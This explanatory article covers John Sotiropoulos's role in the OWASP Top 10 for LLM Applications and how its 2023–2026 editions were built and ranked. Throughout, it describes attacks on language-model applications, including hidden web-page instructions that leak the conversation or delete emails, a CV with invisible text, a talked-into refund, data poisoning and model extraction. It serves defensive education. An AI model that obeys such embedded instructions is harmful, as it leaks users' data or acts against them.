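# John Sotiropoulos and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

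## The list, the project and Sotiropoulos's place in it

John Sotiropoulos is a UK security architect who helped run the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software that uses large language models (LLMs). LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text in response to text. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released the first full version of the list in August 2023 and revised it in editions dated 2025 and 2026. Steve Wilson, a software executive, started the project and still co-leads it, and hundreds of volunteers have contributed. Sotiropoulos joined the core team in 2023, while he worked at the IT company Kainos. He later became a co-lead and took charge of the project's dealings with standards bodies. His current roles at OWASP mostly concern AI agents, which are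 LLM systems that take actions through other software with limited supervision.

### OWASP and its top-ten lists

OWASP is a community of volunteers who write guides and tools, backed by a small foundation. The foundation, a US non-profit since 2004, supplies infrastructure and some operating support. OWASP (2024) described this support as limited when it began seeking sponsors for the LLM project.

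The model for the LLM list was an older top ten for web applications (here "the web Top 10"). Wilson tells the story in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote the first web list in 2001 to give developers a readable account of the worst risks, when most of them had little idea how to build a secure website. By 2021 the web Top 10 drew on data from more than 40 partner organisations. The LLM list had no comparable data at the start and relied on expert votes.

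A top-ten list like this is a teaching device. OWASP calls the LLM list a "standard awareness document" on the project's code repository and "a top list, not an everything list" in a project newsletter (OWASP, 2024). Wilson told contributors that overlap between entries had never bothered him, because he wanted readers to think about the risks and did not need a tidy taxonomy. One attack can therefore fall under two or three entries, and a risk missing from the ten may still matter a great deal to a particular product.

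Each entry in the list has a description, examples, attack scenarios and prevention measures. The list is intended for developers. Wilson explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* that developers were fewer than ChatGPT's users, but were the ones connecting critical systems and data to LLMs. In the same article, Sotiropoulos said he thought the list would also be a "useful compass" for technology leaders working out which risks applied to their business.

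### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM application is software that sends input to a model and uses its output. In *Safeguard your Gen AI journey with the OWASP Top 10*, Sotiropoulos and Wilson (2023) described the common designs in the order they expected companies to adopt them.

In the simplest design, a program passes the user's question to a model that another company hosts, then displays the answer. The program usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user normally doesn't see. A shop might use one to instruct its assistant to discuss only the shop's products and to keep its discount rules private.

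Plugins, which developers now more often call tools, let the model search the web, book a flight or start a workflow in another program. The model produces text that names a function and supplies the details, and the surrounding software then calls that function.

A company may then want answers that draw on its own documents. Sotiropoulos and Wilson give the example of a law firm whose application finds and cites statutes. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts passages of text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, and stores them in a vector database. When a question comes in, the software looks up the closest passages and adds them to the model's input.

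Last, the output may go to a person, a web browser, a database or a system that runs commands. In the most elaborate designs that Sotiropoulos and Wilson covered, several models and outside services form a chain, in which one model's output becomes another's input.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

The model receives the system prompt, the user's question, the retrieved passages and any plugin results as a single sequence of text, which it continues. Developers can insert markers to show where the system prompt stops and a web page starts, and training can make a model give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are part of the input too, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency that clever wording can defeat. A sentence phrased as an order in a retrieved web page may therefore steer the answer.

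Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a fragment of database code into a web form, and a carelessly written program would run it. The standard fix is to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. An LLM offers no such guarantee. In version 1.1 of the list, OWASP (2023) explained that an LLM treats both instructions and outside data as if the user had supplied them, and concluded that no foolproof prevention exists within the model.

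OWASP's name for the resulting attack is prompt injection: input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it in directly or hide it in content that the model will read. One scenario in version 1.1 shows the hidden kind at work:

1. A user asks an LLM application to summarise a web page.
2. The page contains text telling the model to disregard the user's request and insert an image instead. The image's web address is to include a summary of the conversation so far.
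3. The model produces the image link as part of its output.
4. The user's browser tries to load the image, and in doing so sends the private conversation to the attacker's server.

The attacker hasn't stolen a password or ever interacted with the application. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate access uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

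Much of the list follows from this weakness. In the scenario, the browser loaded whatever the model produced, and the list has a separate entry for unchecked use of output. If the application could also have deleted the user's emails, the hidden text could have included an instruction to do that, and the damage would have depended on how much power the developer had given the model. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Other entries have different causes. For example, a thief can copy a model from a badly protected server without using prompt injection.

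Most of the preventions work outside the model for the same reason. OWASP advised developers to give the model the least access its job requires, to ask the user before any sensitive action such as deleting email, and to treat the model as an untrusted user. It also recommended labelling outside content, though only to limit that content's influence. Models were much weaker in 2023, when OWASP gave this advice, but the reasoning has lasted. When OWASP (2026) announced the 2026 edition, it quoted Wilson's view that security should start by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what the system can reach and do.

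### From a private draft to three editions

Wilson began in the spring of 2023 by collecting papers and blog posts on LLM security and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT some examples from the web Top 10 and asked for a draft in the same format. He sent the result to Williams, chief technology officer of Contrast Security, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Wilson produced this version 0.1 alone in one weekend and that OWASP approved the project in May. The project's OWASP code repository dates from 16 May 2023.

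The project then progressed quickly. Wilson counted more than 370 members when OWASP (2023) released version 0.5 as a preview, about a month into the project. By version 0.9, which OWASP (2023) called its release candidate, there were more than 440.

| Version | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 July 2023 | Preview for comment |
| 0.9 | July 2023, exact day not given | Release candidate |
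| 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | First full version |
| 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | Update to version 1.0 |
| 2025 edition | 17 November 2024 | First new edition |
| 2026 edition | 3 August 2026 | Second new edition |

The last two dates come from the download pages, OWASP (2024) and OWASP (2026). The press releases followed two days later in 2024 and a month later in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August for the 2026 edition. The edition dated 2025 came out later than the team had hoped. Just after version 1.0, the team was planning a version 2.0 for early 2024.

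In March 2025 OWASP renamed the project that produces the list the OWASP GenAI Security Project and promoted it to flagship status (OWASP, 2025). The Top 10 is now one of several initiatives in the project, alongside others on AI agents, data security, governance and the testing of systems by simulated attack. Some of Sotiropoulos's titles therefore belong to the list and others to the wider project.

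### Sotiropoulos's posts and the other leaders

Sotiropoulos is in the team credits of version 0.9, with Kainos as his employer, and again in those of version 1.1. An archived OWASP page names 15 people who played "especially key roles" in version 1.0 and whom the project selected to help govern it. The page lists Wilson as overall lead, Mike Finch as design lead, and the other 13, including Sotiropoulos, under the title "Expert".

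This fits with the article he and Wilson wrote for Kainos, dated 11 August 2023, which describes him as part of the core team "providing expertise and governance" and gives his byline as "Core Team Expert". Kainos had an interest in presenting its employee's role well, but Wilson, the project's lead, co-signed the description. By then Sotiropoulos was also speaking publicly for the project. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the team wanted comments from the US, EU and UK standards and cybersecurity agencies, an early sign of the work he would later lead.

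The title of co-lead is harder to date. It appears in *John Sotiropoulos*, an undated profile on the bookseller Alibris' site, written when he was still a senior security architect at Kainos. The profile also lists him as the lead for standards alignment, which means making the list consistent with other bodies' frameworks and getting them to cite it, and as OWASP's lead at the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The US government announced the consortium's launch in February 2024, so the profile is probably no older than that. The programme of OWASP's 2025 European conference also lists the co-lead title and the standards role. By then he was head of AI security at Kainos and led the Agentic Security Initiative, OWASP's group on AI agents. Neither biography gives start dates for these posts. He most likely became co-lead after August 2023, when he still signed himself "Core Team Expert",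 and he held the title by 2025 at the latest.

He seems to have since given up his post on the LLM list. In December 2025, the press release *OWASP GenAI Security Project Releases Top 10 Risks and Mitigations* introduced him as a board member and as co-lead of both the Agentic Security Initiative and its new Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a separate list. His current OWASP profile, *John Sotiropoulos*, lists him as chair of the agentic list, co-lead of the initiative and a member of the GenAI Security Project's board, but does not mention a post on the LLM list. He also seems to have left Kainos, since the profile gives his occupation as founder of a company called Deep Cyber.

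Several other people held the posts that most directly shaped the list. Wilson wrote the first draft and led the project through the 2023 and 2025 editions. Ads Dawson, a security researcher, was in charge of the entries and the release for version 1.1, was still merging changes into the repository in May 2024, and is now the project's technical lead. Scott Clinton was co-project lead when the 2025 edition came out. According to the leadership list on OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* page, he now co-chairs the wider project with Wilson and runs its strategy, operations and growth. Rock Lambros, a former chief information security officer, co-leads the Top 10 with Wilson, and Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names both as leaders of the 2026 edition.

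OWASP did not mention Sotiropoulos in its press releases for the 2025 and 2026 editions. This is weak evidence about his contribution, because each release quotes two project leaders and several sponsors, and neither lists who wrote or reviewed the text. The 2024 release is still a little puzzling, because it calls Clinton co-project lead at about the time Sotiropoulos was using a similar title. There may have been several co-leads, as the phrase "a co-lead" in the conference biography suggests.

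None of these sources credits Sotiropoulos with leading or writing an individual entry. The credits in versions 0.9 and 1.1 list names and employers but do not match people to risks. The current leadership list names a prompt injection lead, Rachel James. OWASP's page for the Top 10 initiative shows one working group for each entry in the 2025 edition and names seven group leads, without saying who leads which group; Sotiropoulos is not one of the seven. An entry is unlikely to have had a single author, at least in the first edition, because a sub-team of at least 12 experts had examined each one by version 0.9.

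## The 2023 edition: ten risks and how they were ranked

### From the first draft to the final ten

Only some of the risks in the draft Wilson made with ChatGPT reached the list OWASP published in August 2023. ReversingLabs, a software security company, printed the draft's ten items: prompt injection, data leakage, inadequate sandboxing, unauthorised code execution, server-side request forgery (tricking a server into fetching something for an attacker), overreliance on generated content, inadequate AI alignment, insufficient access controls, improper error handling and training data poisoning. Several of these were familiar web weaknesses applied to an LLM. Wilson told ReversingLabs he had expected 10 or 15 people to be interested, but 260 had signed up. The group gave itself eight weeks to finish a first version, and he thought agreeing on ten risks would be one of its biggest challenges.

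Members spent a month proposing risks and wrote up 43 of them, by OWASP's count. Infosecurity Magazine reported more than 45 proposals, perhaps because it included ideas that nobody wrote up. After several rounds of voting, the group produced a preview, version 0.5. According to OWASP (2023), it kept and improved half of the items in Wilson's draft, and the other half of its items were new. Four of the items kept are clearly prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. The fifth is probably insufficient access controls, which resembles the version 0.5 entry Permission Issues.

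In response to expert feedback on the preview, OWASP also merged two entries and added one that had just missed the earlier list. It explained these changes in version 0.9 but did not name the entries. Comparing the two lists shows that Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins became Insecure Plugin Design, and that Model Theft was the new entry. The final plugin entry repeats examples from Permission Issues almost word for word. By version 0.9, the expert sub-teams had reviewed every entry, and OWASP asked the public for a last round of comments before version 1.0.

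In The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, an interview from August 2023, core team member Gavin Klondike said he had written the first two entries with a couple of other people. The only evidence of what Sotiropoulos wrote is that the supply chain entry in OWASP's version 0.5 links to a proposal file named "JohnSotiropoulos_InsecurePluginIntegration". He presumably submitted that proposal, but the file name doesn't show how much of it reached the published plugin entry.

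Version 1.1 kept the same ten entries in the same order. According to an OWASP newsletter (2023), the team first corrected errors and inconsistencies, then collected suggestions from the community, and the lead for each entry made the changes. Contributors made 35 suggestions, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023). The update also added the list's first architecture diagram and clarified the boundaries between related risks. The team was still debating whether to call the ten items "vulnerabilities" or "risks", which was a reasonable question because one of them, overreliance, is partly a matter of user behavior.

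### The ten entries

**Prompt injection (LLM01)** is "direct" in OWASP's terms when a user types the instructions and "indirect" when they are in a web page or file. Indirect instructions can be invisible to people. In one example from version 0.9, a CV used tiny text in the same colour as the page to instruct a recruiter's model to recommend the candidate. The main preventions are the limits on access and requests for user approval described above.

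**Insecure output handling (LLM02)** means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. If the output goes to a program that runs commands, an attacker who can influence the model may be able to run code on the server. Klondike described a real case in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building LLM applications, which had fed model output straight into a Python interpreter. OWASP advised developers to validate the model's output before another system acts on it, and to encode text sent to a browser so that the browser displays it instead of executing it. Versions 0.5 and 0.9 had defined this risk as a type of prompt injection, but version 1.1 dropped that description.

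**Training data poisoning (LLM03)** can happen long before anyone uses the application. An attacker plants false, biased or malicious material in the data a model learns from, and the model may then repeat it or acquire a hidden backdoor. On the podcast, Wilson recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations in real time, which let users make it toxic. The main defenses are verifying where data comes from, filtering out anomalies before training and testing the finished model for signs of tampering.

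**Model denial of service (LLM04)** exploits the computing power needed to run a model. Klondike's example was repeatedly sending a one-sentence prompt that asks for a five-paragraph essay, which leaves the processors less time for other people's requests. An attacker can also keep filling the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. In another of OWASP's scenarios, text on a web page causes an LLM-driven tool to request many more pages. Developers can cap input length, requests per user and the number of queued actions.

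**Supply chain vulnerabilities (LLM05)** come from third-party components. In ordinary software, these are code packages, and a vulnerable Python library led to OpenAI's first data breach. LLM applications also depend on pre-trained models, datasets and plugins. An attacker could put a poisoned model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for people to download. OWASP's web page for this entry, *LLM05*, recommends vetting suppliers, including their terms on using customers' data for training, and keeping a signed inventory of components. Standard inventories did not yet cover models and datasets, so OWASP suggested secure model repositories and digital signatures to help fill the gap.

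**Sensitive information disclosure (LLM06)** occurs when an answer reveals private data, which the model may have memorised in training or received from a connected source. It can happen even when the user has no malicious intent. Instructing the model in the system prompt to keep certain things secret offers some protection, but prompt injection can get around it. OWASP therefore recommended removing sensitive data before training and controlling access to outside sources. It also warned against training a model on data that some of its users have no right to see.

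**Insecure plugin design (LLM07)** is for people who write plugins, while the supply chain entry covers third-party plugins. A typical mistake is to accept free text from the model where a few specific values would do. One of OWASP's examples is a weather plugin that accepts a base web address as part of the request. A malicious user substitutes the address of a site they control, and that site's content enters the model's input. A safer plugin would accept separate, narrowly defined values, check each one, and confirm that the user has permission for the action.

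**Excessive agency (LLM08)** concerns the damage a model can do after something has gone wrong, whether the cause is an attack, a badly written prompt, a poor model or something else. In a good example from version 0.5, which version 1.1 left out, a customer service model is instructed to refund no more than one month's fees, but a customer persuades it to refund 100 years' worth. The fix is to enforce the limit in the payment system, where the customer's wording can't change it. The broader preventions are to give the model no more access than its task needs (least privilege) and to require a person's approval.

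**Overreliance (LLM09)** is trusting wrong output without checking it. It doesn't require an attacker, but an attacker can exploit it. For example, if a model recommends a code package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish a malicious package under that name, and a developer who trusts the suggestion may install it. The main way to prevent this is to check answers against trusted sources and review generated code. OWASP also wanted applications to warn users that the model could be wrong.

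**Model theft (LLM10)** covers models stolen by breaking into a server, leaked by an employee, or copied through their public interface. To copy a model through its interface, an attacker sends it many prompts and trains another model on the answers. OWASP noted that this can't reproduce the original perfectly. Still, even a partial copy lets an attacker practise further attacks without the owner noticing. The main defences are strict access controls and monitoring, along with limits on the number of requests to slow copying.

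### One attack, four entries

The divisions between these entries are easier to see in a single attack. In one scenario from version 1.1, a user asks an application to summarise a web page. Text on the page, which the attacker can hide from human readers, tells the model to disregard the user's instructions and delete the user's emails through a plugin. The plugin deletes them. OWASP listed this scenario under prompt injection, but its definitions of three other entries also fit parts of the attack:

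| Step | Entry | Defence at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the hidden text and follows it | Prompt injection (LLM01) | Labelling the page as outside content, which helps but is not reliable |
| The application passes on the model's request to delete emails without checking it | Insecure output handling (LLM02) | Rejecting actions that don't match the user's request |
| The plugin assumes that the user made the request | Insecure plugin design (LLM07) | Asking the user to confirm |
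| The plugin has the power to delete emails, although the task was to summarise a page | Excessive agency (LLM08) | Removing the delete function or giving the plugin read-only access |

Least privilege would make the deletion fail even if the model followed the hidden instruction. An application that only summarises web pages does not need access to a mailbox. If it also summarises email, it could use a plugin that can only read messages, or log in to the mail service with read-only permission. OWASP recommended both measures for a similar case in which a malicious email tricks an assistant into sending spam.

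Some assistants need to delete email, for example to tidy an inbox. Least privilege can't remove the function in those cases, so the user's approval becomes the main safeguard. The plugin or the surrounding application should request that approval, because a compromised model could hide or alter information before the user sees it. Someone who had only asked for a summary would probably notice a request to delete their messages. But people who see such requests all day may approve them out of habit, which is a good reason to remove unnecessary functions first.

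Checking that the model's output is well formed would probably achieve little here, because a request to delete an email can be well formed even if the user never asked for it.

### Why the entries are in this order

Infosecurity Magazine reported that the list was in order of criticality, which the team judged by each risk's sophistication and its relevance to how people use LLMs. As an example of the second criterion, Sotiropoulos told the magazine that prompt injection was first because developers would face it "regardless of what model you use and how you use it". Insecure plugin design was further down because it affects only applications that use plugins. This suggests that the risks affecting the most applications come first.

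The rule fits the top of the list and some of the lower entries fairly well. Insecure output handling affects any application that passes a model's output to a browser or another system, as most do. Excessive agency, in eighth place, usually requires plugins or other tools. Model theft, in last place, is mainly a problem for organisations that have their own model.

Overreliance is the clearest exception. It is ranked ninth, even though people using any LLM application can believe a false answer. Supply chain vulnerabilities also look too low in fifth place, since nearly everyone who uses an LLM depends on someone else's model or software. Training data poisoning, in third place, is also hard to square with the rule. Every model has training data, which could justify the rank, but most developers in 2023 had no control over that data, and the guide that Sotiropoulos wrote with Wilson that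 August discusses poisoning only when a company starts to host or fine-tune its own model.

Other considerations probably affected the votes. Wilson gave The Application Security Podcast a different reason for putting prompt injection first, which was that it was the most exploitable risk at the time. Ease of attack and breadth of exposure both favour prompt injection, but they could rank the other nine risks differently. Voters may also have given less weight to overreliance because it can cause harm without an attacker, although these documents don't include the vote counts or the voters' reasons.

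Much of the order also carried over from the preview, version 0.5. The first five subjects kept their places, as did excessive agency and overreliance. The team merged the two plugin entries, which had been sixth and tenth, and put the combined entry seventh. Data leakage moved up to sixth under its new name, and model theft took the empty tenth place. Model theft had just missed the preview, so it may have come last simply because it was next in line. Sotiropoulos's explanation is a good reason for putting prompt injection first, but it doesn't account for the whole ranking.

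### Using the list by stage of adoption

Ten days after version 1.0, Sotiropoulos and Wilson published a guide explaining how a company should use the list. They organized it by five stages of adoption instead of by rank, and discussed the entries that matter at each stage. They presented the stages as one common path, and a company could skip stages or take them in a different order.

| Stage | Main entries | Examples of their advice |
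|---|---|---|
| Calling a public model | Prompt injection, insecure output handling, overreliance, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain | Have a person review outputs; check whether the provider trains on your data |
| Adding plugins | Prompt injection, supply chain, insecure plugin design, excessive agency | Vet third-party plugins; ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
| Adding your own data | Sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, prompt injection | Control access to documents and vector databases |
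| Hosting and fine-tuning a model | Supply chain, training data poisoning, sensitive information disclosure, model theft, denial of service | Limit request rates; monitor for attempts to clone the model |
| Advanced automation | Most entries, especially excessive agency and overreliance | Restrict functions and permissions; put a person at major decision points |

The same entry, such as sensitive information disclosure, can require different measures at different stages. With a public model, the main worry is that the provider will train on the company's prompts and expose their contents to other users. When the company adds its own documents through RAG, the software can check whether a user has permission to see a document before adding it to the model's input. After fine-tuning, the company has much less control because the model may have memorised the information, and Sotiropoulos and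 Wilson considered it nearly impossible to apply detailed access controls to memorised data. A company with confidential records therefore has a security reason to prefer RAG, even if fine-tuning would produce better answers.

On model theft, they thought traditional extraction, which compares a model's inputs and outputs, was unlikely to work on LLMs because of their size and the variability of their answers. They were more concerned about an attacker using a second LLM to query the target and build a training set from its replies. They suggested that defenders might also use a second LLM to help detect such attacks.

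The placement of denial of service is more debatable. The guide introduces it at the hosting stage, when the company has its own processors to protect. But a company that pays a provider for each request needs spending and usage limits from the first stage, because an attacker could run up a large bill by sending many requests.

Sotiropoulos and Wilson advised companies to start by understanding their own application, then map the risks and preventions to it. They reasoned that different risks apply at each stage, and that a company treating all ten as equally pressing could become overwhelmed or miss something important. A company's most urgent risks may not be the ones ranked highest. For example, a small firm that uses a public model to draft reports has to deal with overreliance immediately, even though it is ranked ninth. The firm can do little about training data poisoning, ranked third,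 because the provider trains the model. If the firm later connects the model to its email, excessive agency becomes one of its most urgent problems.

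## The 2025 revision and the test against incident data

The team first planned the 2025 edition as version 2.0 for early 2024, but published it in November 2024. They added two risks, merged two old entries into others and moved most of the rest up or down the list.

### How the team made the 2025 edition

An early step was a survey. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the people who responded or gave interviews named data privacy as their top concern for AI applications. He was surprised that a group of security people also raised safety and bias.

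The team then invited members to propose new entries from 15 May to 15 June, according to OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), while the existing teams kept improving the entries from version 1.1. The page later listed a deadline of 4 October and four candidates, each with a lead: RAG, backdoor attacks, system prompt leakage and insecure design. System prompt leakage became an entry and kept its name, and the RAG proposal most likely became "vector and embedding weaknesses". The other two didn't get their own entries, though the 2023 entry on training data poisoning already covered backdoors.

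The lead for insecure design was "John S". This could be Sotiropoulos, who seems to have submitted a plugin proposal in 2023, but the page doesn't give a surname and John is a common name. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the edition doesn't quote Sotiropoulos. Wilson and two other project members, Sandy Dunn and Rock Lambros, gave the public explanations of the changes.

In the ITSPmagazine podcast episode *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, Dunn, a chief information security officer, described how the group made decisions. Members reviewed the current list, suggested additions, and took part in votes and polls. When people disagreed, the group tried to resolve the disagreement. Dunn praised Wilson for letting everyone speak without allowing the discussion to become a theoretical argument. OWASP also mentioned feedback from professionals securing LLM applications.

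Some contributors wanted a longer list. Dunn argued for keeping it at ten because readers can work through ten risks, whereas she would find a list of 20 overwhelming. The team therefore merged existing entries to make room for two new ones.

### Where the 2023 entries went

| 2023 rank | 2023 entry | 2025 entry | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Improper output handling | 5 |
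| 3 | Training data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain vulnerabilities | 3 |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | Merged into supply chain vulnerabilities | 3 |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Excessive agency | 6 |
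| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | 9 |
| 10 | Model theft | Merged into unbounded consumption | 10 |
| None | New in 2025 | System prompt leakage | 7 |
| None | New in 2025 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |

Dunn explained both mergers on the podcast. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* supports her on model theft. It covers copying a model by querying it, but the 2023 model theft entry also included break-ins and leaks by employees. Those thefts don't require queries, so they fit poorly under a heading about excessive use. Some companies may not miss the separate entry. Lambros said that a company that downloaded a public model from Hugging Face has little to lose if someone copies it.

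Dunn's account is the only source for the plugin merger. The merger is an awkward fit because the 2023 entry was for people writing their own plugins. A developer looking for that advice in the 2025 edition would probably need two other entries as well. The entry on improper output handling comes close to covering checks on the values a model passes to a plugin, and the entry on excessive agency covers limits on what the plugin can do.

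### What changed and why

Sensitive information disclosure rose the most, from sixth to second. Wilson said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* that developers often assume an LLM will protect private data on its own, but that model outputs and compromised systems had repeatedly exposed it. The higher rank is also consistent with the survey, in which privacy came first.

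Supply chain vulnerabilities rose from fifth to third. Wilson told the magazine that these risks had been mostly theoretical when the first version came out, and that the AI supply chain was now "a dumpster fire of epic proportions". He cited poisoned foundation models (large models that other developers build on) and tainted datasets, but the article doesn't name any cases. The poisoning entry's new title reflects the same concern, since it covers tampering with models as well as their training data.

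**System prompt leakage** is one of the two new entries. Many developers had treated the system prompt as a safe place for information that users shouldn't see, and OWASP said recent incidents had shown that it wasn't. If a shop's system prompt includes the password for its order database, a customer who persuades the assistant to repeat its instructions can then try to log in to the database directly. In a milder case, a sentence in the prompt is the only thing stopping a 90% discount, and a customer who reads it knows what to argue against. In both cases, the developer's mistake was relying on the prompt for secrecy or enforcement.

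**Vector and embedding weaknesses** is the entry for RAG. Wilson called it the biggest development in the new list, because some form of RAG had become the default design for companies' LLM applications. Members had also asked for guidance on securing RAG. An attacker who can add a document to a company's collection might write one that closely resembles a question employees often ask, so that the software retrieves it as if it were a trusted source. The document can supply a false answer or contain a prompt injection. Retrieval can also leak one customer's text to another if they share a vector database and the software doesn't separate their documents properly.

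The 2025 revision broadened denial of service into unbounded consumption, which also includes unexpected costs and poor management of computing resources. It fell from fourth to last, even though OWASP called it a pressing issue in large deployments.

The change from overreliance to misinformation shifted the emphasis from the user's misplaced trust to the false output. Lambros said the original list had focused on technical risks to models, and that the misinformation entry showed how much people had come to depend on LLMs for communication and decisions. He overstated the contrast a little, because the 2023 edition already had an entry on trusting wrong answers.

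Excessive agency rose from eighth to sixth, and OWASP expanded the entry to account for agents. An agent can choose and carry out a series of actions before anyone looks at the result, so its permissions matter more than those of a chatbot with one plugin, which might take a single wrong action in front of the user. Output handling fell from second to fifth, and neither OWASP's announcement nor Dunn gave a reason.

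### The objection to ranking by vote

The order of the 2025 list was based on the opinions of volunteers. Lambros, who joined near the end of the revision, said anyone could join a working group at any time. OWASP counted more than 5,500 members in November 2024 but didn't say in its announcement how many had voted. People who volunteer for a project on LLM security may overrate the risks they study or sell products to address, and the project had no count of real incidents to check their opinions against.

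Commercial interest in the list had grown since 2023. Wilson told ReversingLabs that version 1.0 had been "very grass-roots", but that many commenters on version 2.0 mentioned their companies' interest, and a lot of those companies were AI security start-ups. The project's first sponsors included HiddenLayer, Lakera and Prompt Security, which all sell AI security products. There is no evidence that any of them swayed the vote. People who protect LLM applications for a living also know a lot about how those applications fail, so excluding them would have made the list worse in other ways.

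A different group ranked the risks very differently in Gartner's undated online poll, *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, in which 169 people chose the 2023 entries that most concerned them for the immediate future. Insecure output handling came first with 40%, followed by sensitive information disclosure with 29%. Prompt injection came seventh with 13%. These participants were self-selected too, and nothing shows that they understood the risks better than OWASP's members did. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that prompt injection's first place depends partly on who votes.

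### The 2026 edition and its incident data

OWASP's best answer to the objection came in the next edition. Wilson told ReversingLabs that, for the first time in three years, the project had enough data to influence the ranking. The team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sorted the records by risk. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Cyber Security News and *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) both reported that the community's vote counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

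| Entry in the 2026 edition | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
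| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

OWASP renamed only one entry, the one on system prompts, because it had widened the entry's scope. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP explained that hidden context also includes policy information and the descriptions of tools that a developer gives the model. OWASP advises developers to assume that users could discover all of it, to keep passwords and other secrets out of it, and never to rely on hidden text as the only control on what a user may do.

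The vote matched the incident data on some risks. Infosecurity Magazine reported a close match for sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, said in OWASP's press release that the match was clearest for excessive agency. Zenity backs the project and sells security for agents, so he had a reason to stress that result. But excessive agency's rise to third is also what one would expect as companies give models more tools and permissions.

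Misinformation, for example, ranked far higher in the incident data than in the vote, according to the security company Invicti. OWASP described it as one of the top threats by number of incidents, but it finished seventh. Voters may have seen false answers as a quality problem rather than a security problem, which would be reasonable for many products. A company whose chatbot gives customers wrong information might disagree, and would do better to look at the incident count than at the final rank.

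The published ranks don't show how much the incident data contributed to each move. Improper output handling fell five places, but without the ranking from votes alone, readers can't tell whether members voted it lower or the incident data lowered its rank. OWASP attributed the rise of unbounded consumption to the resources and costs involved in dealing with it, which sounds more like a judgement about burden than a finding from incident records.

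The weights also make it hard to explain why prompt injection came first, because it would not have made the top ten by raw incidents alone. If the team had taken a weighted average of each risk's ranks in the vote and the incident count, a risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. A risk ranked second in both would have scored 2 and ranked above it. Sensitive information disclosure was probably close to second in both. So the team presumably either combined scores instead of ranks, which would let a big lead in the vote offset a low incident count, or adjusted the order by judgement at the end.

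The team couldn't sort 1,075 of the records, about 14%, and those may not have been a random sample. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular pieces of software, while harm databases depend on someone noticing and reporting the damage. A simple tally also counts a trivial leak the same as a disaster. These limits made it defensible to give the incidents only a quarter of the weight in the first year, but that weighting means the objection to voting still applies to most of the ranking.

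### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP explained the gap between prompt injection's rank and its incident count in a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quoted: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the public count understates a risk that experienced teams are spending substantial sums to control.

This is plausible, and it fits OWASP's advice to put the main controls outside the model. If a model follows a hidden instruction but has no power to do damage, there may be no incident to report. Similarly, a town with good flood barriers has few floods, but it would be unwise to remove the barriers on that evidence.

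However, the count would also be low if experts had overrated the threat. The explanation also has to account for the other entries. Sensitive information disclosure ranked high on both measures, even though companies work hard to prevent leaks of personal data too. OWASP would need to show that defences against prompt injection are unusually effective, or unusually good at keeping failures out of public view. Unusual effectiveness is hard to reconcile with Dunn's statement on ITSPmagazine's podcast that there is no complete fix without redesigning LLMs.

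The way people record incidents could also produce a low count, even if the experts are right and the defences are poor. Prompt injection is often the first step in an attack whose visible result falls under another entry. If a hidden instruction causes an assistant to send private files to a stranger, the victim may report a data leak and never learn about the instruction. A classifier would probably file that report under sensitive information disclosure. Prompt injection is also a general weakness of LLMs, so people may not report it as a separate flaw in each application. This explanation seems at least as likely as OWASP's, and both could be true.

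Sotiropoulos's reason for putting prompt injection first in 2023 was that developers face it whatever model they use. That reason doesn't depend on the count. But it is about exposure, so it doesn't establish how often attackers succeed or how much harm they do.

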